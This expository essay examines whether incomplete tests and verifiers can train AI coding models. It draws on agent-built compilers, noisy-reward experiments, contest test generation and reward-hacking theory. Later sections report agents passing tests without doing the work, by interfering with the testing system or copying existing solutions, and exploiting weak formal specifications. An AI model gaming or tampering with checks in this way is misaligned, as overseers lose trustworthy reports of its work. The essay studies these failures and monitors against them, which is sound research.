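The best documented case is a C compiler. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code, for just under $20,000 in fees. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites, including one that developers of the established compiler GCC use to look for obscure faults.

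Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He had to find good test suites, write scripts to build other people's software, and watch for mistakes the existing tests missed so he could add tests for them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks. He thinks the verifier has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

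The tests became much less useful when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Building the kernel is a single task that either works or doesn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. He compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug involved the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. Different agents could then fix different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

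The compiler also has serious shortcomings:

- It can't produce a small enough version of the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its version takes more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for that step.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still faulty, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- It fails to build some projects.
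- The programs it produces are slower than GCC's even when GCC has all its optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, and new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. We would expect the slow output if the tests mostly check whether a program gives the right result, since passing them doesn't require speed. But Carlini had assigned agents to work on speed, so a gap in the tests may not be the whole explanation. In a review for Modular, Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, compared the result to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project.

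The $20,000 also excludes Carlini's own time and the work he got for free, including the decades GCC's developers had spent on the compiler and its tests. For someone who had to produce an equivalent oracle first, the cost premise would hold by a wide margin.

Later models did better on smaller programs. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model must rebuild 25 programs without seeing their source code. The model can run the original programs any number of times, and it gets documentation and some example tests. Each rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides 34 percent of the tests on average, so that a program that only stores the visible answers fails.

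One of the 25 is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Its program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command that changes dates. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

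Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that at least one run got a perfect score in 17 of the 25 cases, and that the best run scored over 99 percent in four more. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. The models may have seen the source code of these open-source programs during training. Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of the results, because the models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised.

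Exact matching rewards the model for reproducing the original program's bugs, a drawback that doesn't affect the score. If the original mishandles a date, the copy has to mishandle it in the same way. Anyone who wanted a better program would have to find those bugs and correct the expected answers.

A stricter kind of matching needs no test inputs. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes three months of using AI agents to recover the source code of a popular shooting game from the finished product. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, the game was *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, and 83 percent of its functions now match the original byte for byte. One can check a function by compiling the new source code and comparing the result with the original machine code. If they match, the function behaves the same as the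 original on every possible input. But source code that behaves identically can compile to different bytes, so this check also rejects some correct work.

Companies also have uses for rebuilt software. Barnett and colleagues conceded in 2025 that exact replication was an unusual task for a programmer, but *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several large rewrites from the months before November 2026. GitHub, for example, moved the software that runs its Copilot agents to a different programming language, which took about 800,000 lines of new code. Tools for such work use the old program as an oracle. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes one for Claude Code that runs the old and new versions on identical inputs, allows for small rounding differences, and inserts faults to see whether the tests catch them.

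### Software that does not yet exist

When developers add a feature to an existing program, the old version can still supply the answers for everything that should stay the same. Barr and colleagues write this as

D_new = D_old ∪ ΔD

where D_old is the oracle for the old version and ΔD covers the new behaviour. People have to provide only ΔD, which for a small feature is a small part of the whole. If the developers want to change something the program already does, they also have to overrule the old oracle on those inputs. And for a program with no predecessor, ΔD is everything.

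Even then, not every answer has to come from a person. For example, when a new app divides a restaurant bill, the shares must add up to the bill, and typing the names in a different order must not change what anyone pays. A tool can check both rules on millions of random bills. If three people split £10.00 equally at £3.33 each, they are a penny short, so the first rule requires somebody to pay £3.34, and the second prevents the app from picking whoever comes first on the list. Neither rule determines who should pay the extra penny. Somebody has to decide that, as well as whether the tip depends on what each person ate and what happens when a guest leaves early.

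Each of these decisions may take a minute, and each determines the expected answer for an unlimited number of bills. The human effort therefore depends on the number of decisions, not the number of tests. A bill-splitting app may need a dozen decisions, which is far less work than writing the app by hand. A PDF reader, with its special cases for damaged files, may need thousands, and making them may take almost as much work as writing the reader by hand.

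Some of what people want from new software is also hard to state as a rule. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) say that grading is easy when a comprehensive test suite already exists, but that it is far harder to judge whether an AI system follows the open-ended instructions of a customer who has no full specification in mind, or whether its code will be easy to maintain. A reference implementation doesn't help with either. There is no earlier version of what the customer wants to compare against, and two programs that match on every test can differ greatly in how hard they are to change a year later.

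## What a model learns from an incomplete check

An incomplete check is enough for training if better attempts score higher than worse ones on average, because the trainer scores thousands of attempts and doesn't put any of them to use. A customer who accepts a program because it passed some tests, by contrast, needs those tests to be right about that program. This difference is the main reply to the completeness premise, which holds that an incomplete check does not produce the wanted behaviour.

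### How a poor check can still teach

Suppose a share p of a model's attempts at a task are right. Right attempts pass the check with probability a, and wrong ones with probability b. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the mean reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p

When a check passes correct programs more often than incorrect ones, a model's mean reward rises with the share of its programs that are correct. For example, a check might pass 95 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of incorrect ones, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model that is correct 30 percent of the time then gets a mean reward of 0.565. If training raises that share to 60 percent, the mean reward rises to 0.73.

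If a check passes 95 percent of correct programs and 40 percent of incorrect ones, and 30 percent of attempts are correct, about half of the programs that pass are wrong. No customer should rely on such a check, but training on it still makes correct programs more likely over many attempts. The average score is 0.565, and after the trainer subtracts it, correct attempts score 0.95 − 0.565 = +0.385 on average and incorrect ones score 0.40 − 0.565 = −0.165.

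The derivation assumes that all wrong attempts pass equally often, but in practice some mistakes pass more often than others. Suppose half of the wrong programs have a bug that lets them pass 60 percent of the time, and the other half have one that lets them pass 20 percent of the time. Wrong programs still pass 40 percent of the time overall, but those with the first bug score slightly above the average of 0.565, so training makes them more common at first. As right programs become more common, the average rises past 0.60 and programs with the first bug become rarer too. A wrong attempt that always passes would keep its advantage over right ones, and the next section covers such attempts.

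Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn the same idea into an equation for the speed of learning. In a simplified model of a widely used training algorithm, the share of right attempts changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (a − b)/σ · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of each update and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The sign of a − b determines whether the model gets better or worse, and errors in the check otherwise affect only how quickly. In theory, then, a trainer can make up for a poor check with more computing. The rate is also zero when p is zero, since training then has no right attempts to reinforce.

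Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model that was learning to write Python. The model improved when a was greater than b and got worse when a was smaller than b. The results gave less support to the idea that errors affect only the speed of learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the scores in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. The model scored 20.8 when trained without errors. With a − b at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

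Checks for mathematics usually do better than that. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. A rule that compares final answers passed 89.6 percent of right answers and no wrong ones. A language model judge passed 83.8 percent of right answers and 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so a − b was still about 0.5.

### How much error training has tolerated

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of questions, so that wrong answers to them scored 1 and right answers 0. The model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards and about 5 percent before training. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes a equal to b, training failed, as the equation predicts.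 According to Gupta and Joshi, a Llama model collapsed with only 30 percent of rewards reversed, although a − b was still 0.4.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance for errors in coding. They used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for the share of tests it passed. When the test results had no errors added, the trained model scored 0.890 on exercises it hadn't trained on. When they reversed every test result for a random 20 percent of the groups of attempts, the score fell by less than one percentage point, and at 30 percent it fell by about two. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95 percent interval at the 20 percent rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

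Errors in individual attempts did more harm. An error rate of only 10 percent lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. One likely reason is that when every attempt at an exercise is right, reversing all the scores leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing. But reversing just one score teaches the model to avoid a right answer.

Random errors are a poor model of gaps in a check, however. The three guest-list tests described earlier pass the same faulty function every time, so repeating them doesn't average out the error. Zhu and Kang (2026) make a similar objection in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and study errors that persist. Earlier researchers had trained a model on mathematics problems whose stored answers were all supposed to be wrong, and reported nearly the same accuracy as with correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 percent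 of those "wrong" answers were right. When they removed these and trained on the rest, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The derivation explains this result. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, right attempts fail and some wrong ones pass, so a is smaller than b for that question. When only 10 percent of the stored answers were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang also found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a popular collection of database queries. They corrected these by hand, and models trained on the corrected examples were 5 to 12 percent more accurate than models trained on the originals.

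A test suite with missing tests still passes correct programs, unlike one with a wrong expected answer. Zhang (2026) studied the effect of missing tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The MBPP exercises have about three tests each, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more for each exercise. Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 exercises using the original tests, then trained it again from the same starting point using only the extra ones. Zhang ran each version five times and used the extra tests to score both on other exercises. The version trained with 34 times as many tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had fixed the main analysis before seeing the data, and two other small models gave similar results.

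The original tests rewarded bad code. They raised the average training reward by about 8 points, and roughly half of the programs that passed them but failed the extra tests were wrong. But these programs were no more common at the end of training than at the start, and the untrained model already wrote the same ones. The model doesn't seem to have learned to look for gaps in the tests.

This is strong evidence against the completeness premise for short exercises and small models. The largest of the three models had only 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so a more capable model might still find gaps that these missed. The experiment also suggests that trainers can save labour by fixing only the gaps that the model finds. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model, and these were enough to predict fairly well where the original tests would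 reward wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem.

When errors follow a pattern, neither the overall error rate nor a − b is enough to predict the result. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes controlled experiments on a relatively simple task in which some patterns of error only delayed learning, some stopped it early, and some ruined the model's performance. Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from the wider literature. The result depends most on whether the model can find a kind of wrong answer that the check passes and learn to produce it.

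### Better tests for contest problems

Gaps in the tests matter more in programming contests, where a program can look right and still be wrong or far too slow. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTS*, report that 60 percent of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a well-known collection of problems, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46 percent of the passing programs give right answers but are too slow for the official tests. Contest organisers keep the official tests secret for about 80 percent of problems, so He and colleagues built a system that produces new ones with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It works in six steps:

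1. GPT-4o writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules of the problem.
2. It writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem.
3. It writes a program that generates random inputs. If nearly all random inputs would have the same answer, such as "yes", it writes a separate generator for each possible answer.
4. It lists plausible but flawed ways of solving the problem, and writes generators meant to make each one fail.
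5. The validator discards inputs that break the rules.
6. Up to eight correct programs written by people compute the expected outputs. If two of them agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs, the system keeps the outputs they agree on.

A quarter of the problems have more than one acceptable output, so GPT-4o also writes a function that checks whether two outputs are equivalent.

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation of the work, gives an example of the fourth step. The task is to find the largest number of moves a player can make along a row of squares, starting on any square and moving right as long as the next square is no higher. One flawed program tries every starting square in turn. If the heights are random, each try ends after a step or two, so the program is fast. GPT-4o wrote a test with 100,000 squares in descending order of height, on which the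 same program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time.

He and colleagues compared their tests with earlier ones on programs whose official verdicts they could obtain. Precision is the share of passing programs that are right, and recall is the share of right programs that pass. In the 2025 results, the new tests' precision was 11.3 percentage points higher on average and their recall 17.5 points higher. The 2026 figures are 11.2 and 11.0. The improvement was greatest on hard problems. The table compares the new tests with those in TACO, an earlier collection, on programs that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for the hardest problems from AtCoder, a contest site. He and colleagues give only percentages, so the counts are the smallest whole numbers that fit them.

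| Tests | Right programs that passed, out of 19 | Wrong programs that passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13 | 47 | 22% |
| New tests, small inputs only | 18 | 155 | 10% |
| New tests, small and random inputs | 18 | 13 | 58% |
| New tests, all inputs | 18 | 12 | 60% |

Random inputs accounted for most of the flawed programs caught here, and the inputs designed to break such programs caught only one more. In the 2026 results, the designed inputs helped more, raising average precision from 64.7 to 79.2 percent for the same model. The new tests had little advantage on programs that people had submitted to another site, Codeforces, with slightly lower precision than TACO's but higher recall.

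To find out whether better tests lead to better training, He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same set of about 5,000 problems, one with TACO's tests and the other with the new tests. They then gave both models 105 problems from a different benchmark.

| Qwen3-4B | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
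| After training with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| After training with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that test quality matters a great deal for reinforcement learning. With ten attempts, the new tests helped the model solve nine more problems than before, and TACO's tests helped it solve one more. With a single attempt, the differences amounted to fewer than three problems, so they are weak evidence that TACO's tests did harm.

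According to the derivation, TACO's tests should have helped. On the hardest AtCoder problems, they passed 68 percent of the right programs and at most 30 percent of the wrong ones. The 30 percent limit follows from the table, which shows at least 155 wrong programs. The most likely reason the tests did not help is that some wrong programs passed more often than others. A slow program that gives right answers will pass a suite of small inputs every time, and it is often easier to write than a fast one.

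Test quality seemed to matter less when the model learned from a teacher. He and colleagues collected about 46,600 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 17.0 to 32.9 percent. When they kept only the 13,000 solutions that passed the new tests, the rate rose to just 25.2 percent. But the filter also shrank the training set by nearly three quarters, so the comparison shows only that more examples can help more than cleaner ones. A fair test of quality would compare sets of the same size.

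In one comparison, Qwen3-4B learned from about 5,000 of its own solutions that had passed the tests, the same number that had failed, or a random mixture of both. The passing solutions raised the share of problems it solved within ten attempts from 56.2 to 60.0 percent, while the failing ones lowered it to 54.9 percent. All three sets made the model worse at solving problems in one attempt.

The system costs 23 cents per problem in fees, but it depends on people having already solved the problems. He and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have done so in other areas of programming, and that the system's tests are still not as good as the ones people write.

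### What the starting model already knows

Imitation would depend less on the tests because a teacher's solution shows each step of a method, whereas a score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. Such a score can't show a model how to sort a list, so a model that learns only from scores gets most of its methods from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text and code.

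The methods a model has learned come with habits, which can meet requirements the check omits if they are the habits of a competent builder acting in good faith. For example, a model that has learned a standard way of removing duplicates has usually also learned to handle an empty list. Rewarding the method in training strengthens that habit too, even if no test includes an empty list.

Lv and colleagues tested how little a reward needs to specify. They chose 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", and rewarded their Qwen model for using them, with a penalty for repetition. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. The model's score on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2 percent, less than six points below the peak with correct rewards. They conclude that the model had learned to reason in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mainly made it use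 that ability.

The score then fell as training continued, because the model had begun to re-examine finished solutions repeatedly and ran out of space before answering. The incomplete check was enough to bring out an existing skill but not to maintain it, which gives the completeness premise some support.

The rise from 5 percent may also exaggerate how much the model learned. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that untrained Qwen models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat format. If a model starts with an unsuitable prompt, part of its improvement may come from learning to present answers in the form the checker requires.

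### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improved even when the reward contained no information. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward passes right and wrong attempts equally often, so the derivation predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

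One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the surprising gains to this contamination. On a new set of problems that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That pattern suggests the model was learning to format its answers.

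Another explanation is clipping, a limit on how much one training update can change the probability of an output. Clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which suits these problems, so strengthening that habit could raise the score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gain, that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and that strong models from other families can also benefit.

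The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offered an explanation based on what the starting model can already do. Two models that trained on identical attempts with identical coin-toss rewards changed by different amounts. Another experiment used strings of random text in place of the questions, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The paper's explanation is that the prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

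These experiments support the idea that pretraining supplies much of what a reward leaves out. They also weaken the evidence for the main reply, because a model may improve after training with an incomplete check without learning anything from the check. To rule this out, researchers can train another copy with random rewards. Lv and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they reversed half the rewards in one run. That run failed, so the models in their other runs must have learned something from the rewards. Many other results lack such a comparison. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

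### Measuring what training added

Scores can also mislead when the models being compared get different numbers of attempts. Tu and colleagues point out that published comparisons often allow the trained model more attempts than the original. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the trained model gets 64 attempts and the original gets one, most of the apparent improvement may come from the extra attempts.

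Tu and colleagues reran several well-known models under matched conditions and found that some of the reported improvements shrank substantially or disappeared. Different prompts and versions of the test questions also shifted scores by several points. Tu and colleagues still consider training on verifiable rewards effective, but they think claims of better reasoning should remain provisional until researchers match the number of attempts and check for memorised questions.

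In some studies, the original model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, which suggests that training mostly makes the model quicker to find answers it could already find. Other studies, which train for longer or reward unusual solutions, report answers that the original model doesn't find however many attempts it gets. If the first studies are right about most training, an incomplete check can save labour only on tasks the original model sometimes gets right. Tu and colleagues think both effects occur, depending on the original model and how it is trained.

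### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even a real improvement in passing tests may not give a customer what they want. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the code that METR inspected was ready to use. Common problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting, which a project's tests don't usually check for.

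METR followed this up with newer models in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, with tests for each. METR asked maintainers of some of those projects to review solutions written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors normally would, so some of the rejected solutions were probably easy to fix.

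Passing the tests was clearly not enough for these maintainers, who would have rejected half of the solutions that passed. Somebody would have to add style and documentation requirements to the check, or spend time correcting each of those solutions. But the maintainers would have accepted the other half, even though the tests didn't check whether the code was readable or suited the rest of the project.

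## When training exploits what a check leaves out

Some wrong attempts pass a check more often than right ones because they exploit a gap in it. The mean-reward derivation in the previous section leaves these out because it treats all wrong attempts alike. Training makes whatever passes most often more common, even if it starts out very rare. This effect is the best defence of the completeness premise.

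### Three kinds of attempt

Suppose that at the start of training, 30 percent of a model's attempts at a task are correct, and these pass the check 95 percent of the time. Another 69.9 percent are wrong in ordinary ways and pass 10 percent of the time. The remaining 0.1 percent exploit a gap in the check and always pass.

Suppose also that each step of training makes a group grow or shrink in proportion to the difference between its pass rate and the average. Over many small steps, the group's share becomes proportional to

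starting share × exp(s × pass rate)

where s measures the amount of training so far. At s = 10 this gives 0.3 × e^9.5 ≈ 4,008 for the right attempts, 0.699 × e^1 ≈ 1.9 for the ordinary wrong ones, and 0.001 × e^10 ≈ 22 for those that use the gap. Dividing each number by the total turns it back into a share.

| s | Right | Ordinary wrong | Use the gap | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 35.6% |
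| 10 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 96.1% | almost 0 | 3.9% | 95.2% |
| 114 | 50% | almost 0 | 50% | 97.5% |
| 200 | 1.3% | almost 0 | 98.7% | 99.9% |

Training on this check first makes the model very good at the task, then ruins its performance. The share of correct attempts peaks just after s = 10, but the pass rate keeps rising, so a trainer who watches only the pass rate won't notice the decline.

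The right attempts start out 300 times as common as those that use the gap. That ratio shrinks by a factor of e^0.05 for each unit of s, so the two groups are equally common when e^(0.05s) = 300, near s = 114. Making the gap attempts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, would only delay this to near s = 252, a little more than twice as much training.

The check's false negatives also matter. Suppose honest attempts start out 300 times as common as attempts that use the gap. If honest attempts always passed, that ratio would hold however long training went on. But if they pass only 60 percent of the time, as they might on a hard task, the two kinds become equally common near s = 14.

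Real training is more complicated than these equations. Pass rates within a group can change, and training can only strengthen attempts that the model actually makes. If one attempt in a million uses a gap, a run of 200,000 attempts has an 82 percent chance of containing no such attempt. Still, there is evidence that training roughly follows equations of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimated a single learning constant from one run and used it to predict how much rewards would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The report also used measurements taken before training to predict whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards.

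### When a proxy reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this kind of reversal is possible at all. They compare the true reward, which scores what people want, with a proxy, the reward that training uses. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

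J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

Their main theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also assumes that the available policies include an open set (roughly, a policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities). Under these assumptions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered, because those also include an open set.

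Average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. When two rewards use different weights, a change in the policy can raise one average and lower the other. In the same way, a walker heading west-north-west would go up a slope that rises to the north but down one that rises to the north-east.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, this proxy is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning only the attic, on nine days in ten, earns an average of 0.9 a day on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy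 higher. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. But language models choose their words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by small amounts, so the stricter result is the relevant one for them, not the result for finite sets.

However, the theorem requires less than the completeness premise does, because a specification can be sufficient while far from complete. The proxy has to match the true reward, but many details may not affect the true reward. If the host of the party doesn't care how a function treats "Ann Lee" and "ann lee", a check that ignores the difference can still rank every policy correctly.

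The theorem also doesn't establish how much harm a hackable proxy does or whether training will find the bad policy. In the cleaning example, the worse policy loses a tenth of a room. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but that error in the ranking does no harm because a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

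*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also criticises the definition as too restrictive and proposes another. The new definition applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it gets less true reward than the reference policy. The check in the three-group example is hackable under this definition, since the policy that scores highest on it always uses the gap. But the model doesn't become worse than it was before training until about s = 131, when the share of right attempts falls back below 30 percent.

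*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and an AI system that maximises an objective mentioning only some of them. More of any feature is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The paper proves that for any level of well-being, however low, the person ends up at or below it if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The theorem also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

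In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two. The total benefit rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two of the four features they score.

These assumptions don't fit the guest-list function, because passing its tests doesn't use up anything the host cares about, and a bad function in a sandbox can do only limited harm. They better fit an agent that works on real systems with limited time. It can save time by skipping precautions that nobody scores, and the damage can be very large. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried to the end, so it doesn't apply to a trainer who stops at s = 10.

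### A formal verifier with weak specifications

A formal verifier should be especially hard to exploit, because its proofs cover every possible input. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on exercises in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in formal verifier. A program earned 1 if the verifier proved it correct, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that changed the specification or switched off the verifier also earned 0. On 265 exercises that the model hadn't trained on, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

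Tan then examined the model's attempts at five of these exercises. Some specifications were so weak that a program could meet them without doing the task. One required only that the result not be negative, which is even weaker than the sorting specification that asked only for an ordered list. Others included a function that already computed the answer, so the program only had to call it. The verifier was right every time, because the programs did meet their specifications. Five exercises are too few to show how much of the improvement was real.

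To remove the weak specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks from a larger collection on difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the answer it gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. A new training run on these tasks reached an average reward of only 0.247 on held-out tasks and ended at 0.097.

Harder tasks give a model less to learn from, because more groups of attempts fail completely. If a model solves a task once in 50 attempts, a group of eight has a 15 percent chance of containing a success. If it solves the task once in 300 attempts, the chance is under 3 percent. Many of the easy passes had come from weak specifications, so removing those passes made the reward more accurate but rarer.

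By the end of a later run, the model solved 31.1 percent of held-out tasks within four attempts. It received the verifier's error messages between attempts, but Tan had also switched to a 30-billion-parameter model and changed the reward, so we can't tell which change helped. Nearly all the programs that passed did so on the first attempt, which suggests that the model had learned little about using the messages to fix its programs.

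Tan concludes that training with a verifier removes the need for a learned reward model but moves reward design "into the formal artifact". This is very close to the argument that verifiable rewards only move the work. But a model identified the 1,185 tasks that failed the filter, and Tan left them out of the training set instead of writing complete specifications for them.

### Watching how the model passes

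The Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes similar problems in training coding agents. It judges verifiers on three qualities:

- Scalability: whether the verifier can score enough attempts for training at an acceptable cost.
- Faithfulness: how much of what the user wants the score reflects.
- Robustness: whether the score stays reliable on unusual inputs and as the model gets better at exploiting it.

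The team argues that most existing verifiers have only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language model judges are scalable and more faithful, but a strong model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to score millions of attempts.

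The team trained agents on bug fixes and other changes from real software projects, and used tests to score their work. Before training, a model-based judge inspected each task and its software and decided whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private conversations. Some tests required output that reproduced a typo in the original code. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

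Even on a good task, an agent may be able to pass the tests without doing the work. The team had already blocked several known ways to do this. The pass rate was 60.0 percent overall, 72.3 percent for the 4.3 percent of attempts that found an existing solution, and 41.5 percent for attempts that interfered with the testing system. If those rates held on comparable tasks, training would make finding existing solutions more common and interfering with the tests rarer. But agents may have interfered mainly on tasks they were failing anyway.

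The team therefore added a monitor that examined everything an agent did during an attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts in a sample of attempts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives the averages across three benchmarks.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
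| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All attempts that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better by nearly eight percentage points if only test results are counted. During its training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of legitimate solutions fell sharply, much as in the three-group example. So gaps in a check can do serious damage in practice without lowering the score.

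The improvement is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it. The monitor that penalised shortcuts during training was also used to classify solutions as legitimate afterwards, so any shortcut it failed to detect would count as legitimate. An independent review of the solutions would be a better test.

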